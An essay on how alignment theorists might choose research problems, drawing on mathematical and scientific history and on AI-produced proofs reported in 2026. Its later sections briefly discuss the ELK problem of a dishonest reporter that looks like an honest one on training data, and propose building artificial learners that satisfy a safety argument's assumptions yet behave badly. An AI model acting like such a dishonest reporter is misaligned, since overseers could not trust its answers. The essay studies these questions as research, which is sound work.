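In 1949 André Weil made several conjectures about how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems, such as arithmetic where the numbers wrap around at a prime p. For an elliptic curve, the number of solutions, including one extra point "at infinity", is within 2√p of p + 1, so for p = 101 it is between 82 and 122. Weil wanted similar results for equations in any number of variables. He saw that they would follow from a suitable version of cohomology, a tool that topologists use to count holes in shapes, but no existing version worked for these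 number systems.

Alexander Grothendieck compared a hard problem to a nut, which you can attack with a hammer and chisel or soak until the shell opens in your hand. He also compared the slower method to a sea that rises around a rock so gradually that nothing seems to happen until the water has surrounded it. Theorists who want to understand agency in general before they try to align anything could take this indirect approach as their model.

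However, Grothendieck knew which problem he wanted to solve, because Weil had already described what the theory should do. He expected the deepest of Weil's conjectures to follow from some further general conjectures, but nobody could prove those. In 1973 his former student Pierre Deligne proved it without them. He needed Grothendieck's general theory, but he also had to attack the problem directly, with a trick that Robert Rankin had used in 1939 to study modular forms.

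The Poincaré conjecture, from 1904, is a better example of a problem solved head-on. It says that a finite three-dimensional space with no edge is a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Mathematicians proved the corresponding statement for the more tractable cases first, five or more dimensions around 1960 and four in 1982, but their methods didn't work in three dimensions.

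Richard Hamilton found a way to start in 1982, with an equation called the Ricci flow:

∂g/∂t = −2 Ric(g)

Here g describes distances in the space and Ric(g) describes its curvature. The flow smooths out curvature roughly as heat spreads through a metal bar, so a lumpy sphere should become round. Hamilton proved that this happens when the curvature is positive in a suitable sense. Otherwise the space can develop a thin neck that pinches off first. Hamilton proposed cutting the neck, capping the ends and continuing the flow, but he couldn't rule out some kinds of pinching that would ruin the procedure.

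In 2002 and 2003, Grigori Perelman ruled out certain singularities that had blocked Richard Hamilton's attempt to prove the Poincaré conjecture with Ricci flow. He used a quantity that behaves like entropy and never decreases along the flow. Perelman could attack this obstacle directly because Hamilton had spent twenty years identifying it.

### A detour through surfaces

The invention of the transistor is a case from outside mathematics. In *MATS Models*, Wentworth uses the writer Jason Crawford's account of how its inventors went back and forth between theory and devices. In 1945 William Shockley of Bell Labs designed an amplifier in which an electric field would control the current through a slice of semiconductor. The effect was far too small. John Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface were blocking the field, so he and Walter Brattain studied surfaces. In December 1947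 they had a working amplifier, though it used a different mechanism from Shockley's design.

Wentworth's explanation is that there are far too many possible theories and experiments to try them all, so researchers need each to narrow down the other. He therefore put his MATS participants in teams of three, each with a theorist, an experimentalist, and someone to draw out the others' ideas and write them up.

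The story also shows how a side problem can be worth pursuing. Bardeen and Brattain studied surface electrons because these seemed to explain why the direct attempt to build an amplifier had failed.

### Whether anyone can see the bridge

In each of these cases, the people who solved the main problem had an argument that solving the side problem would solve the main one, or at least remove a known obstacle. Ribet's argument was a theorem, Hamilton's was a programme with a gap, and Bardeen's was a plausible guess.

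Sometimes people see only afterwards that work on one problem helps solve another. *The Work of Hong Wang* (Sogge, 2026) describes how Abram Besicovitch came to a question about integrating functions of two variables in 1917. To answer it, he constructed a set in the plane that has no area but contains a line segment of length 1 in every direction. He didn't know that Sōichi Kakeya, in Japan, was asking how little area a needle needs to turn around. In 1971 Charles Fefferman used Besicovitch's construction to show that, in two or more dimensions, a natural way of rebuilding a function from its frequencies often fails. These sets have been central to that part of mathematics ever since.

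Besicovitch could not have given this as a reason for his project, because the link appeared 54 years later. The same thing happened faster in biology. Researchers who wanted to edit genes spent years engineering proteins to cut DNA at chosen places, while others studied odd repeated sequences in the DNA of microbes. The repeats turned out to be part of a bacterial defence against viruses, which biochemists made into the gene-editing tool CRISPR in 2012.

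AI systems may be good at finding such links. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. A mathematician quoted by The Decoder said that number theory had more to contribute to such questions "than we suspected", and expected number theorists to look at other problems in geometry.

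These cases support following curiosity, but they don't help anyone choose among side problems. A junior theorist who says "this will help with alignment" should be able to explain how, even if the explanation has gaps. If they can't, they may still be right, but they are relying on someone like Fefferman to find the connection, which could take fifty years.

They could also try to connect one problem to another. Frey and Ribet did this by showing that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow if certain elliptic curves were modular, which Wiles later proved. UK AISI attempts this when it looks for gaps in a safety case, such as the exceptions that the theorem about debate allows. A theorist who proved whether closing one such gap would be enough would help everyone who has to choose a project.

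### What happened in autumn 2026

AI systems have since solved several famous problems, and these cases complicate the picture. The local smoothing conjecture is about waves. A spread-out wave can focus to a sharp peak at one moment, but the peak matters less if you average over a stretch of time, and the conjecture says how much less. Xiangyu Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, sets out how it leads to three others:

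local smoothing ⇒ Bochner–Riesz ⇒ restriction ⇒ Kakeya

The last of these, the Kakeya conjecture, is that a set containing a unit segment in every direction must have full dimension, even if its volume is zero. Mathematicians had known for years that each of the four conjectures implies the next. Much of their effort went into Kakeya, the weakest, and in 2025 Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl settled it in three dimensions, in three papers totaling more than 300 pages. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the strongest conjecture, and therefore all four, in every dimension.

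Local smoothing implies Kakeya, so any proof of local smoothing would also prove Kakeya. The successful approach didn't deal with Kakeya separately, though a sensible mentor might have told students to work on it first. Similarly, even if a mentor is right that every solution to alignment must include a solution to some problem, it doesn't follow that anyone should start with that problem.

OpenAI's model attacked the main problem directly, but with methods from outside the usual literature on it. Most earlier work split a wave into pieces travelling in different directions and estimated their combined size at one scale after another. Xiangyu Wang suggests that each of these estimates may lose some information about how the pieces cancel. The model's proof instead tracks a kind of energy that includes the interference between the pieces and obeys an exact balance law. Work by Denis Serre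 is a precedent, and its simplest case gives the classical comparison between a shape's volume and its surface area.

Partial results can lose much of their value when this happens. *Restriction estimates using multilinear Kakeya* (2026) gave the best known bounds on the restriction problem in several dimensions, including nine, but OpenAI's proof superseded them soon after they became public. The paper argues that its method is interesting in its own right, which may be true, but the bounds are no longer a step towards solving the problem.

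The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, seem to offer a clearer case of an easier problem leading to a harder one. The question was whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that some 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found a blowup in September 2026. Their solution allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. In November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with much help from AI, proved that a blowup can happen with no outside force.

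The methods give no indication that the first result helped with the second, even though it came first. In September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* how Alpöge and Buckmaster had produced forced blowups in some related equations. They repeatedly added small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow and let the existing flow amplify them, while keeping the outside force smooth. Tao thought the method would probably extend to Navier–Stokes.

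The November proof took another route. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says the proof starts with a computer-built approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies nearby. This was one of the routes experts expected, and in September Tao (2026) had called the numerical search for such solutions the "mainstream" approach. His November account doesn't credit the forced result, but it is only a few lines long, so the earlier work may have helped in ways he doesn't mention.

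For the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the earlier work with a force is more likely to have helped. OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for the Euler equation* proves blowup without a force by having each wave amplify a smaller one, and notes that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had used a similar technique with a force. The easier version seems to have helped in only one of the two problems, even though removing the force looks like the same step in both.

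### Proving that a method misses the difficulty

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a class of methods will fail. The best-known example concerns P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay imagined giving every program access to an *oracle*, a device that answers some type of question in a single step. Many standard proofs about computation treat programs as black boxes, so they remain valid with any oracle.

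Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. If a proof that settled the question worked with every oracle, it would contradict one of these results, so no such proof can exist. This is the *relativisation* barrier. A proof may still be possible, but it must use something about how programs work inside.

*Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (Tao, 2014) identified an obstacle to proving that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equation never blow up. Tao altered the equation but kept its energy law and essentially all the upper bounds that a large class of arguments relied on, then showed that solutions of the altered equation can blow up. An argument that used only those properties would therefore have proved something false about the altered equation. The warning looks even stronger after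 November 2026, because solutions of the real equation can blow up too.

In his claim about the hard bit of alignment, Soares argues that most plans would fail even if they succeeded on their own terms. This has the same form as a barrier result, but it comes without a proof. Proving it would require defining the class of plans and what counts as success, and alignment theorists don't agree on either.

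Alignment has some smaller results of this kind. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that you can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone. For example, someone who wants to win at chess and plays well makes the same moves as someone who wants to lose but always picks the wrong moves for losing. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, so a method for inferring what people want needs some further assumption about how their choices relate to their wishes.

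The two reporters in the ELK game are another example, because a method that uses only their answers on the training data can't distinguish the honest one. Like relativisation, this is a reason to look inside. But it is a weak barrier in practice, because real training favours some of the networks that fit the data over others, in ways that nobody can yet describe exactly, and it may favour the honest one.

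None of these results shows that the methods AI companies now use must fail on more capable systems. Tao's approach suggests how a junior theorist might look for such a result. They could take a safety argument, list everything it assumes about the AI, and try to construct a simple artificial learner that meets every assumption and still behaves badly. If they succeed, the argument needs another assumption, and if they keep failing, they may learn why it works.

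### What the success stories leave out

Histories of great discoveries omit most side problems, because most led nowhere. In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, suggested that atoms were knotted rings in an invisible fluid. Peter Guthrie Tait spent years sorting knots, partly because he hoped to explain the chemical elements. His tables helped found knot theory, but they didn't help explain the elements, because atoms aren't knots.

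The histories also don't record how many people tried each approach. Suppose that 1,000 people work on side problems and five of them solve a great problem, while ten people attack great problems directly and one succeeds. Someone who reads only about the successes will see that five out of six were indirect, but the direct workers succeeded 10% of the time and the others 0.5% of the time. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could favour either approach. Many people have also failed head-on, including the hundreds who sent in wrong proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem in the first year after a large German prize was announced in 1908.

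Famous problems are also an unrepresentative sample. A problem solved by the first direct attempt doesn't stay open long enough to become famous, so most famous problems are ones where the obvious approach had already failed. Alignment is a young field, and nobody knows whether the obvious approaches to its central problems will fail too.

Mathematicians can also risk detours because they can recognise a solution when they reach it. A referee's questions exposed the gap in Wiles's first proof within months. Other mathematicians spent about three years checking Perelman's proof. A computer can now check a proof that no person has read, though OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

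An alignment theorist can have a computer check a proof, but the computer can't check whether the theorem's definition of "honest" or "corrigible" fits the system that a company is about to release. If the definition is wrong, the proof will still pass the check, but the result won't carry over from the side problem to the main one.
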